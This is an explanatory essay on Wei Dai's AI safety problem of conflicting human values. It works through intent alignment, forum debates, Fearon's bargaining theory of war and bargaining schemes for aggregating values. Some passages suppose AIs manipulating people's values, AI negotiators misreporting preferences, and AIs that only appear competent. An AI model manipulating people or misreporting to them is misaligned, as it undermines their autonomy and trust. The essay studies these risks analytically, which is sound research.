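# Value differences and conflicts between humans as an AI safety problem

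## The problem and its place in Wei Dai's list

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers often describe this task as if one person gave the instructions and lived with the results. But people disagree over money, land and religion, and an AI that faithfully serves one person also supports that person's side of the disagreement. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a programmer and writer on AI risk, included "Value differences/conflicts between humans" in a list of safety problems he had tried over the years to make understandable.

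Dai wrote the cryptography library Crypto++ (1995) and published b-money (1998), a design for a digital currency that predates Bitcoin. He also proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and does not revise it as observations come in. He says he was the first to argue for a pause in AI development because safety is technically hard, in 2004 and again in 2011. Much of his thinking on AI appears in short forum posts and comments, so readers have to piece together his view of human conflict from several exchanges.

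### Whose intent an aligned AI follows

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, deliberately defined "alignment" narrowly, calling an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This property is now usually called intent alignment, and it concerns only the AI's motive. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching him her tastes would make him a better assistant without making him any more aligned. Christiano also set aside the problem of working out which course of action is right. An aligned AI would try to work that out, as a human assistant might, but could fail.

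Suppose Anna wants to build an extension that would shade her neighbour Ben's kitchen, and Ben objects. Each has an AI with perfect intent alignment. Anna's AI finds precedents in her favour, drafts the application and works out which objections the planning office tends to reject. Ben's AI finds an old covenant on the land and writes to everyone else in the street. Neither system has malfunctioned, and both neighbours are now better equipped to fight the dispute. If Anna cares about Ben's kitchen, her AI will take it into account, but only because she does. Christiano wrote his definition of intent alignment for a single operator, and it gives no guidance on whose wishes should count when two operators want incompatible things.

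Making an AI serve one person (single-user alignment) does not by itself make AI serve many people whose values differ (multi-user alignment).

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make a similar distinction in economic terms. They call an AI system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The difference lies in externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias, but the program picks up the bias anyway from names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted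 wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and continues to use it after learning that it is sharply increasing political polarization. The system does what Mark wants but harms society, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Korinek and Balwit propose more robust implementation to address direct failures, and governance through norms, laws, markets and technical architecture to address social ones. As a benchmark, they describe "ideal social alignment", in which a social welfare function ranks outcomes by how well everyone fares. They think this is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks only some pairs of outcomes.

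That may be enough for Mark's case, where a wide public is harmed for the sake of one man's engagement figures. It helps less with Anna and Ben, who rank the extension in opposite ways, because a partial ordering may well leave exactly those outcomes unranked. The problem is harder when the parties also disagree about what a good outcome would be, since there may then be no "broader goals of society" for a system to match. Dai's title covers this harder case as well as a simple conflict of interests.

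### How the case of many people came up

Dai objected to Christiano's narrow definition soon after it appeared on the forums. He agreed that it was useful to separate an AI's motivation from its competence, but he complained that the split moved problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", where they would look less important. He named two such problems, helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano conceded that he should not have described the problems his definition left out as much less urgent, but he still wanted separate words for separate problems so that people could compare their importance. Neither man was discussing conflicts between users as such, but the exchange shows that a problem's absence from the definition of intent alignment is not evidence that the problem is small.

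In two short posts in late 2018, Dai argued that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people, so designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. A person given sudden power or strange new choices may behave as badly as a program given data unlike anything in its training. Dai also argued that people would use their AIs to manipulate one another's values. He has called this subject "human safety problems" and "human-AI safety", and has asked other researchers to develop it and gather evidence of how serious the problems are.

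A toy example from the discussion of those posts comes closest to the later item on conflict. Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone creates an aligned AI that is very good at developing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody build the weapons. But if more than one nation has the AI, and "aligned" means aligned to the user, weapons research advances much faster than all other research and the world is worse off. Dai suggested that an AI especially good at reaching agreements with other AIs might help, but he wondered whether a user could always override such an agreement. The example is simplified and assumes without argument that the nations would fail to restrain themselves, but it shows how harm could follow even when every AI obeys its owner.

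In 2019 Dai spent a couple of hours listing the main sources of AI risk. The original list had 26 entries. Several touched on relations between AIs, such as extortion, and on the corruption of human values, but none dealt directly with aligning many AIs to many people. William Saunders pointed out the gap in a comment and credited the topic to another researcher, Andrew Critch. Dai agreed and added an entry on the failure to learn how to handle alignment with many humans and many AIs, even after someone has solved it for one human and one AI. At Saunders's suggestion he also added the danger that a group with a narrow range of values, such as a religious or ideological movement, might control AI and impose those values on everyone else.

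The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) raises the question independently. It argues that aligning an AI with "humans in general" will be very hard because humans are not aligned with each other at any level of organization above the individual. The post estimates at least a 70% chance that someone had already considered the question exhaustively.

### The list of November 2025

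Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) sorts his work into four groups. One covers philosophical problems, such as the foundations of probability, decision theory and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true). Another covers problems with particular ideas, including utilitarianism and corrigibility (an AI's property of letting people correct it or switch it off). A third covers strategy, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while holding back for safety. The fourth is human-AI safety, which Dai defines as "x- and s-risks arising from the interaction between human nature and AI design". X-risks, or existential risks, threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects; s-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

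Dai lists conflict between humans first in the human-AI safety group. The group also includes the claim that morality is often a product of status games, with frightening results, and the existence of zero-sum values such as status, where one person can rise only if another falls. He then applies the machine learning term "distributional shift" to people. The term describes what happens when a system meets conditions unlike those that shaped it. Power granted by AI, for instance over future space colonies, might corrupt human values or reveal that they were dismaying all along. AIs might also manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it.

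Most of these neighbouring entries have a short explanation or an example, but the entry on value differences and conflicts has only a title. Dai does not say there how such conflicts would lead to catastrophe, or whether he means wars, elections or the division of future wealth.

Dai mentions the entry once in the comments on the post. A commenter had argued that explaining problems to the people who build AI was futile, because markets and governments would adopt only the alignment research that served them. The commenter called this a conflict-theoretic view. Conflict theory holds that disputes come from opposed interests, while mistake theory traces them to errors that better reasoning could correct. Dai replied that he was uncertain between the two and that the answer depended partly on metaethics, since if everyone should ultimately converge on the same values, all present conflicts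 are really mistakes. He thought a mixture quite possible, and cited "Value differences/conflicts between humans" to show that he does acknowledge conflict theory. The entry therefore seems meant for disagreements that might survive any amount of clear thinking, although Dai does not put it in those words. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 podcast interview with Dai, also discusses whether a good future needs philosophical convergence or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

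The same commenter wanted to spread AI power more widely. Dai answered that this would make almost all the problems on his list worse, and that the commenter's real complaint was about market competition, which would continue among many small holders of AI. He did not explain how the change would affect each problem. It could worsen human conflict by giving more people the means to pursue their quarrels, or reduce it by making it harder for any one party to settle every quarrel by force.

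### Legible and illegible problems

Dai gave the reason for making the list in a post five days earlier, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to follow, or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or to allow its release, while a problem they understand remains open. Solving such a problem therefore removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and leaves less time for the problems that nobody in charge has noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then delay release because of it.

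When asked for examples, Wei Dai named some problems that are legible to most companies, such as an AI that says it wants humans to go extinct or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. He explained that illegible problems were harder to illustrate because most readers would think a true example wasn't a real problem. After repeated requests, he published the November list. He notes that some of its entries have become more legible over time, while others remain largely illegible to many important groups. He singles out AI's philosophical competence, its ability to reason well about philosophical questions, as a problem that still seems largely illegible. He does not say in either post how legible the problem of human conflict is.

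Several commenters doubted that leaders stop even for legible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". In reply to a similar doubt, Dai said his argument still works if one replaces "legible" problems with those actually likely to delay a release. The revised argument is valid, but if very few problems delay a release, explaining human conflict to company leaders may not delay anything.

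Human conflict fits awkwardly into the scheme because politicians know that people have opposed values but may not realize that this might be a safety problem even when AI works as intended. They could miss it because a developer who tests whether a model obeys its user will find nothing wrong with Anna's AI or with Ben's.

A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that researchers should rank the problems by how plausible a story of catastrophe they can tell for each one, assuming an AI that is already corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The commenter added that the longer a problem circulates without such a story, the more likely it is to be "terminally illegible" and harmless if left unsolved. Dai's closest answer was a reply to someone else, who had asked whether anyone had made progress on his problems. He wrote that he explains them mainly to lower the chance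 that advanced AI is built or deployed while company leaders, officials and voters are unaware of them or do not grasp their importance. That is a reason for caution, but it does not explain how any of the problems would lead to catastrophe.

The test by elapsed time works only if people have been looking. But seven years after Dai's first posts on the subject, the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page was still a stub, with four posts by Dai at the top.

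Under the earlier post, a commenter had also suggested that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until after the creation of a corrigible AI, which people could correct as they learned more. Dai replied with a link to one of his older comments on unsolved questions in morality. The commenter granted that the older comment's worry about human morality counts against a corrigible AI, because someone has to decide when and how to correct it, and public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones. Another participant added that whatever system makes those decisions becomes the thing that needs aligning. Human disagreement is therefore a bad problem to postpone, since people would have to agree on who controls the AI before they could use it to settle anything else. It is still reasonable to ask how this disagreement would lead to catastrophe, and an answer has to explain why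 obedient AIs would make human conflicts more destructive than they already are.

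## How AI that serves its user could worsen human conflict

Dai's other posts supply most of the explanation missing from his list, and the theory of war supplies the rest. The whole argument runs like this:

1. People's values may stay far apart even after careful reflection. Dai argued this in 2021.
2. An AI with intent alignment acts on its user's values, so it carries these differences into whatever it does. This follows from the definition of intent alignment, and Dai's toy example about nuclear weapons depends on it.
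3. People can also use such AIs to change one another's values, and users whose values are simple and certain have an advantage. Dai argued this in 2018.
4. Whoever controls the strongest AI may be able to impose their values on everyone else for good. A version of this danger is in Dai's 2019 list.
5. People who see such a defeat coming have a reason to fight while they still can. This step is not Dai's. It comes from political scientists who study why wars happen.

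### Whether reflection would bring people together

Alignment researchers often imagine someone who suspects that their moral beliefs are confused and would gladly correct them by reasoning. Dai thinks this describes moral philosophers, many of his fellow researchers and few other people. In 2021 he contrasted it with an account from Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, in which people display virtue to earn standing in their group and come to experience the group's rules as facts. Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of which were anonymous. That is some evidence that people like to get credit for good deeds, but it doesn't show that their moral beliefs would survive honest examination, which the argument depends on.

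Dai's more worrying point about AI is that someone might ask an aligned AI to help them become more moral, and might partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. A faithful AI would help them reduce those doubts. Dai wrote that a part of him was more scared of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of one in which an AI wipes out biological life. He included his own circle in the criticism, agreeing that moral philosophers also play a status game, in a group that awards status differently.

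Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, disagreed in the comments. She argued that people already have values, which are largely genetic and fixed, and that philosophy and status games mainly determine which values people pretend to have. She was confident that her values were close enough to most people's that she should look for a reasonable compromise, and she thought bargaining rules could provide one. She added that if values do come from long reflection, an AI that disrupts that reflection is failing its own user, so researchers should first study this as a problem of single-user alignment.

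Dai said Kosoy's theory was unfamiliar to him and asked why she believed it. Kosoy had not written up her case, but pointed to existing theories of signalling, among other things. Dai thought that if he worked out his values by reasoning while most people got theirs from a status game, the results would probably be very different. He added that people's natural concern for others had not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. He agreed that her point about single-user alignment was reasonable.

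Neither of them produced evidence that would settle the matter. But even if values are innate, people need not share them, since studies in behaviour genetics indicate that many values differ between people partly because their genes differ. Whether people sincerely hold the values they profess may also matter little for conflict, because an AI that does what its user asks will act on a pretended value too, as long as the user keeps up the pretence.

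### Using AI to change other people's values

When many AIs have different owners, each owner has a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai pointed out in 2018 that this holds even when the victims lose more than the manipulator gains. He expected manipulation to be easier than defending against it. An AI can learn to manipulate because success is easy to measure. Its owner can check whether the target accepts the new values or starts behaving in ways that benefit the owner. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how to specify the difference. A person could cut off all outside contact, even with friends who might be repeating what an AI told them, but would then lose the conversations through which people improve their moral views.

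Dai also thought the contest would favour users with simple values, or users who think their values are simple. He gave little explanation, but it might work as follows. Suppose Anna and Ben, the quarrelling neighbours, also differ about religion. Anna is certain of her faith and can tell her AI to spread it and to shield her from every argument against it. Ben is still making up his mind. He wants his AI to let good arguments through, including those for Anna's religion, which means bad arguments can get through too.

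One commenter doubted that human judgement was so fragile, because people can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition has gone wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning often check each other well enough against human persuaders. But he suggested Nazism and cults as cases where the check had failed, and he thought it unlikely to hold against a much stronger persuader. Persuasion experiments can test that prediction. The supposed advantage of certainty is harder to test, and it doesn't help a group against others that are equally certain of incompatible things.

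Another commenter asked why corrupted values deserved more attention than other harms from competing AIs, such as an arms race. Dai replied that AIs might solve the general problem of harmful competition by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging verifiably. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect each side's prior power, and the contest over values would by default leave people with complex and uncertain values in a weak position.

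### Why different values need not lead to war

The argument so far shows that people would have plenty to fight about, but not why they would fight. War destroys things both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders don't reach a settlement that avoids this destruction, and his answer became the standard bargaining model of war.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both therefore do better by agreeing to any split that gives A more than 50 but less than 70. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer a split to fighting when A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining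 range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting.

This calculation doesn't depend on why A and B want the prize. They could have entirely different moralities and still prefer a deal. But the model assumes that they can divide the prize, that neither likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that neither enjoys fighting for its own sake. Deep differences in values can make some of these assumptions false.

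Fearon mentions abortion as an issue that might not allow compromise, but he finds indivisibility a less convincing explanation for conflict than others. Rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that apparently indivisible issues are really problems of commitment. For example, a coin toss does less damage than a war, but it only settles the dispute if the loser honours the result.

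Bargaining is harder when one side values the fight itself. If punishing B were worth 25 to A, whoever won, A could expect 75 from fighting, while B would never offer more than 70. No deal would then be acceptable to both, even with perfect information and complete trust. If the status-game view of morality is right, the harm would be greatest here, because a group that awards status for attacking its enemies may treat the fight as a benefit.

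### How rational sides end up fighting

Two other mechanisms can cause war even when there is a deal both sides would prefer. One is hidden information. If A believes it would win with probability 0.8 and B believes it would win with probability 0.5, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 40, which adds up to more than the prize of 100. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a battle plan may ruin it. Fearon concludes that ordinary diplomacy can't always resolve the disagreement.

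The other mechanism is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping its promises. Suppose A's chance of winning a fight will fall from 0.6 now to 0.2 next year. A fight next year would be worth 10 to A and 70 to B, so B would accept no bargain that gave it less than 70, which would leave A at most 30. Fighting now is worth 50 to A. B would promise A a share of 55 to keep the peace, but both know that next year B will be strong enough to renegotiate. Unless B can commit to the deal, A does better by attacking now.

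B may not be able to prevent this by conceding more now. In Fearon's full model, the prize yields a payoff every year. Suppose the payoff is 100 and both sides value next year's at 0.9 of this year's. A permanent victory is then worth 1,000, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, B will give A only what A could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = 190, or 171 at today's value. Waiting is therefore worth at most 271, so A attacks. In general, the declining side attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising side's chances of victory now and later, and *c* is the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one year's prize. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.001.

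In this model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. Better communication alone would not help, since both sides may already understand each other's motives perfectly.

Fearon also considers an advantage for whoever strikes first. If A's chance of winning were 0.75 when it attacked first and 0.45 when B did, the difference of 0.3 would exceed the combined costs of 0.2, and any split would leave at least one side tempted to attack. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range than eliminate it. The case is still relevant because Dai's *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* lists "likely offense dominance", the expectation that AI will favour attackers over defenders.

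### What AI would change

A rival's breakthrough in AI might cause a sudden fall like A's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", which lets a country get its way across every form of power and stay in that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could provide one, because the country would also have to make the expected harm from retaliation bearable. The forum post *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* puts the chance of gaining one above 50% for a country that develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on its own. Neither view has much support yet. But rivals may consider a preventive attack just because they believe such an advantage is possible.

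AI could reduce hidden information or add to it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might help monitor arms control agreements and make leaders less prone to misperception. But they also explain that inspectors can't count AI capability as they count missiles, and that current methods of assessing it are imprecise. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

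Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and misaligned AIs, but some of its points also apply to people who use AI against each other. An AI's test scores are a poor guide to the odds of winning a war. Capabilities may also jump suddenly, and Goldstein notes that bargaining works better when power shifts gradually. More openness won't necessarily help, since a country that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more willing to attack.

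Making promises credible looks harder. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI might allow countries to bind themselves. Better lie detection might show that a leader means to keep a treaty, but that leader could later be replaced or have a change of mind. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, in which rivals may expect a country's aims to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Dai has a similar worry about power corrupting people. An aggressive government could also promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word, because the gains would far outweigh the damage to its reputation. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals start out uncertain, since modest reassurance might then prevent an attack.

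An AI that refused to help its own country dominate others would be a stronger guarantee. Patell and Guest propose, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave. But such an AI would sometimes refuse to do what its operator wants, so it would be less intent-aligned. Rivals would also need to know that the operator couldn't secretly retrain it.

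Faithful help can even hurt the person who receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a small game. A defender either guesses which of two equally likely states is true or declines to guess, while an attacker chooses between moves L and R. The defender loses 10 for a wrong guess. A right guess gets the defender 2 against L and 4 against R, and declining gets 1 against L and 3 against R. The attacker prefers L if the defender will guess correctly and R if the defender will decline.

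Without AI, guessing the state is too risky, so the defender declines, the attacker plays R and the defender gets 3. If the defender has an AI that knows the true state and can reveal it privately, the attacker expects a correct guess and plays L, so the defender gets only 2. The defender would do better if the AI stayed silent, but the attacker can't rely on that, because if the attacker played R, the AI could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by speaking. The defender could fix this problem with a way to commit the AI to silence, but not by making the AI more loyal.

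### Who should hold AI power

The bargaining model takes opposed interests as given, as conflict theory does. In a 2025 exchange with a commenter under *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, Dai said that in practice he works mostly on the assumptions of mistake theory. One reason he gave was that he has little talent for power struggles and has not prepared for one, so he is "kind of screwed anyway" if conflict theory is true. He also argued that because ethics is so unsettled, people should be unsure of their own values, including how selfish to be. He thought that people this unsure should not be grabbing all the power they can at everyone else's expense, and that an AI adviser that was good at philosophy might convince its user of this in time.

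The commenter, who thought persuasion was futile, pointed out that many AI labs had started with leaders very concerned about safety, and that the market had pushed them into a race anyway. The commenter wanted outsiders to weaken the big developers by supporting protests and lawsuits, disapproving of people who work for them, and spreading AI power through open research and open-source software. Another participant replied that lab leaders would surely accept a ready-made solution to loss of control, since they would die too. On this view, they are at odds because some would like superintelligence to make them rulers of the universe.

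Dai objected that spreading AI power would worsen almost every item on his list, and he doubted that the average person would be easier to interest in metaethics than a lab leader. He also argued that if investors and competitors prevent a worried leader from slowing down, a leader with more concentrated power should be easier to persuade. Dai called markets a definite problem but was not sure whether concentrated power was good or bad in itself. He wanted international agreements and government regulation or bans to override the market. The commenter thought the pressure came from the chance of gaining huge power over others, which would produce an arms race between countries even without markets. He or she expected that if power were more spread out, competition would fall back to normal economic levels and leave people some room to do the right thing.

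The bargaining model partly supports the commenter. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because it can then avoid an attack. Sharing AI between rivals could work the same way. Giving it to everyone is riskier, because many more parties have to judge one another's strength and trust one another's promises. A single holder could also do great harm if attack is easier than defence.

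Dai's first choice is to pause or stop AI development. He has argued that an early pause would build the institutions and precedent for later ones. A pause would also help with the problem of shifting power, because A has less reason to attack this year if B will be no stronger next year, though Dai does not make this argument. But each side would be promising to pause, and would have to be able to check that the other was keeping its promise.

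Improving AI's philosophical competence is part of his plan B. He worries that AI will advance more slowly in philosophy than in fields like mathematics and coding, where training data is plentiful and feedback is fast, and that persuasive AIs could even set philosophy back by making bad ideas sound plausible. He also worries that better philosophical reasoning might make AI more capable in general, that there may not be time to achieve it, and that developers could more easily produce an AI that only appears competent. He has since suggested that good advice on high-level strategy might matter even more if a pause proves impossible.

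AI advisers might not bring people together in any case. When someone proposed structuring public deliberation so that better arguments win over time, Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Philosophers who have read the same literature can still reach very different conclusions. AIs may also give different answers to different people, and Dai has asked what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy. He thinks a solution probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works) that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

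## Bargaining and value aggregation as remedies

Even if people never reach the same values through argument, they might still agree on a procedure for deciding what AI does. Vanessa Kosoy suggested one to Dai in their 2021 exchange. A powerful AI would learn what every living person wants and then choose an outcome by cooperative bargaining. This method compares how much each person gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. Kosoy set the disagreement point at "everyone dies", assuming that without an aligned AI, somebody would eventually build one that killed everybody. Each person would then get an outcome at least as good as death.

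That is a low minimum, and Kosoy expected a sensible rule to do much better. She claimed it would do at least as well as a future in which the AI builds a private utopia for every person, as isolated from the others as that person likes. The AI could populate these worlds with newly created people, and groups that agreed on a common utopia could share one. She wanted the vast majority of people to find the result much better than extinction and to think that improving on it was not worth starting an AI race or a war.

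### Dai's objections to private utopias

Dai wasn't sure that very isolated utopias would work, because competition for status takes up much of people's lives. He also asked what would stop people from simulating their enemies and punishing them. Kosoy replied that nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent, though people could still create low-status characters to lord over, which she admitted could be bad. Dai then asked why the bargaining would produce a ban on simulating people without their consent. If a big bloc wants to punish X, and only X and a few others object, the bargain might protect everybody except X.

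His other objection was about scale. He guessed that private utopias would fall about midway between extinction and a true global utopia on a logarithmic scale. If extinction is worth 1 and utopia 10⁴⁰ (invented numbers), the midpoint is 10²⁰, which is far better than extinction but, on a linear scale, only one part in 10²⁰ of what was possible. Kosoy answered that hardly anyone, herself included, is a utilitarian, and that if most people turned out to be, the bargain would give them a universe they liked. Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but he thinks something close to utilitarianism may well be right, and he wanted a future that would not be a huge disappointment if he later came to that conclusion.

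Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to worry about separate futures that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Everyone may value some shared moral good, but each person would rather let others contribute to it and keep their own resources for private simulations. Without a way to compel contributions, the good goes unfunded. This is an objection to private utopias as a final arrangement, but a weaker one to Kosoy's full proposal, because a bargain among everyone could include an agreement to contribute.

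### Two bargaining rules

Whether the bargain protects X depends on the bargaining rule. The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule measures each person's gain as a share of the most that person could gain from any acceptable bargain, and picks the outcome where these shares are equal and as large as possible. If no available outcome makes the shares equal, a natural substitute is to maximize the smallest one.

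Suppose nine people want a tenth punished, death is worth 0 to everyone, and the AI has only two options.

| Outcome | Each of the nine | The tenth | Product of gains | Smallest share of best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.8 |
| Punishment | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The Nash rule chooses punishment, while maximizing the smallest share chooses peace, because punishment leaves the tenth person with only a quarter of their best case of 0.8. The rules differ less sharply if the AI can choose by lottery. The AI would then punish with probability 0.8 under the Nash rule and about 0.21 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

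Kosoy had already noted that the Nash rule could go badly for infamous people whom millions want to hurt. If hurting someone raises the gains of a million other people by 0.001% each, the product of those gains grows about 22,000-fold. The overall product would therefore rise even if the victim kept only slightly more than a 22,000th of their former gain. She thought Kalai-Smorodinsky looked better, unless people's best cases differed enormously. Under either rule, she thought a few people with extreme preferences might ruin the bargain for everyone, and the AI might have to filter them out. Another commenter thought such people were nearly certain to exist and saw no principled way to decide whom to exclude.

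### Setting aside preferences about other people

Kosoy then proposed a two-stage procedure that makes less use of exclusion. She called its main operation "denosing", after "nosy preferences", which are preferences about how other people live. It works like this:

1. The AI rewrites each person's utility function as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what that person would like them to be. In symbols, (Dᵢu)(xᵢ, y) = max over x₋ᵢ of u(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y), where xᵢ is person i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and y is whatever nobody can observe directly.
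2. It bargains with the rewritten functions, using "everyone dies" as the disagreement point, and gets a provisional outcome.
3. It works out what that outcome is worth to each person under the original, unedited functions. Those values become the new disagreement point.
4. It bargains again from there, this time with the original functions.

In the example, suppose the nine care only about what the tenth experiences. After step 1, each of them scores peace at 1.0, as though the tenth were suffering, and so has no reason to prefer real punishment. The tenth prefers peace, so peace is the provisional outcome. Step 3 sets the new disagreement point at 0.8 for everyone, which rules out punishment because it would cut the tenth to 0.2. The final step still allows trades. For example, if Alice's and Bob's utopias each contain something that its owner barely values and the other person hates, the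 AI removes both things.

The same commenter pointed out that someone might want to feel an enemy's suffering from the inside, in every detail, so that their own experiences would contain a copy of the enemy. If people may choose such experiences freely, step 3 builds the copy's suffering into the disagreement point, and the enemy can't bargain it away. If the copy counts as the enemy, someone who asked to experience Hitler suffering might get Hitler's wildest fantasies instead. Kosoy hoped that a mathematical theory of when a physical process is running a particular mind would let the AI exclude such preferences, but conceded that the theory she had in mind still had bigger problems. The commenter suspected that people could get around such a restriction by describing the enemy indirectly.

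Kosoy's bargain also includes only people alive when the AI is launched, so future people matter only if people alive then care about them. The commenter worried that a tenth of the population might refuse ever to share power with later generations. Kosoy was willing to let them keep a tenth of the power permanently in exchange for their agreement.

### AI lawyers

These remedies all assume that the AI knows what people want, but people have a reason to misreport their preferences when their reports affect the bargain. Kosoy suggested giving each person a virtual "AI lawyer" that would submit whatever claims served its client best. Clients would have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and skilled negotiators would lose their advantage.

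Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive as their clients to lie to everyone else. Suppose two clients are dividing 100 units and each would accept any share rather than die. A lawyer can gain by declaring that the client would rather die than accept less than 60, because this rules out splits that are worse for the client. If both lawyers do this, no split remains and everyone dies. Each lawyer would exaggerate until the extra risk of failure outweighed the likely gain, so the chance of total failure could not be zero. The same incentive to bluff helps cause wars in Fearon's model. Dai added that if failure actually meant something milder than death, lawyers who knew this would lie more, and bargaining would fail more often.

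Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. She listed alternatives such as having the AI inspect scanned minds, building perfect lie detectors (which might miss self-deception), or learning people's values from data that predates the incentive to lie. Most known ways of giving people an incentive to be honest rely on money, which she thought didn't apply here.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes a different approach to failed bargaining. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off. A safe one, roughly speaking, changes how the parties negotiate so that all of them do better whatever strategies they started with. For example, they might make conflict less destructive but commit to bargain as if it were still as destructive as before. That commitment would address Dai's worry about milder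 failures if the lawyers could make it credibly, and nobody would have to agree first on which deals are fair. Kosoy's scheme requires such an agreement, and the nine and the tenth would disagree about whether to use the Nash rule.

### When people disagree about the facts

People with different values often also have different beliefs. John Harsanyi proved that if people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent acting for them must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) showed that when beliefs differ, the weights must instead shift towards whoever predicts better.

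If Alice gave rain a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, an AI that began by weighting them equally would favour Alice by 9 to 1 after it rained. After three rainy days in a row, with the same forecasts each day, the ratio would be 729 to 1. The weights would shift this way even if what Alice and Bob wanted had nothing to do with rain.

Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice, who is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob, who is 90% sure it will be green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives it all to Alice when it is red and all to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would choose this bet in advance, but a robot that gives fixed weights to their interests cannot offer it. This approach is called "negotiable reinforcement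 learning", a name from an earlier paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch's main motive was to prevent AI races. Two countries might build rival AIs if they could not agree on a policy for a shared one, and a policy that reflected each side's own expectations would look better to both.

A commenter on Dai's 2019 list of AI risks suggested that this rule could be dangerous if AIs negotiating for people agreed to it and it wasn't what those people really wanted. Dai replied by citing work on "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts.

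The standard example is a duel. Two men each value winning at 1 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure he will win. Each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, which is better than the 0 he gets by staying at home, so both accept. But they can't both be right, because the probabilities they assign to winning add up to 1.7. Whoever wins, their combined payoff is −4. If they had the same beliefs, at least one would refuse, since fighting is worthwhile only for someone with more than a five in six chance of winning. If fighting and staying at home are the only options, an AI that makes every Pareto improvement it can must arrange the duel.

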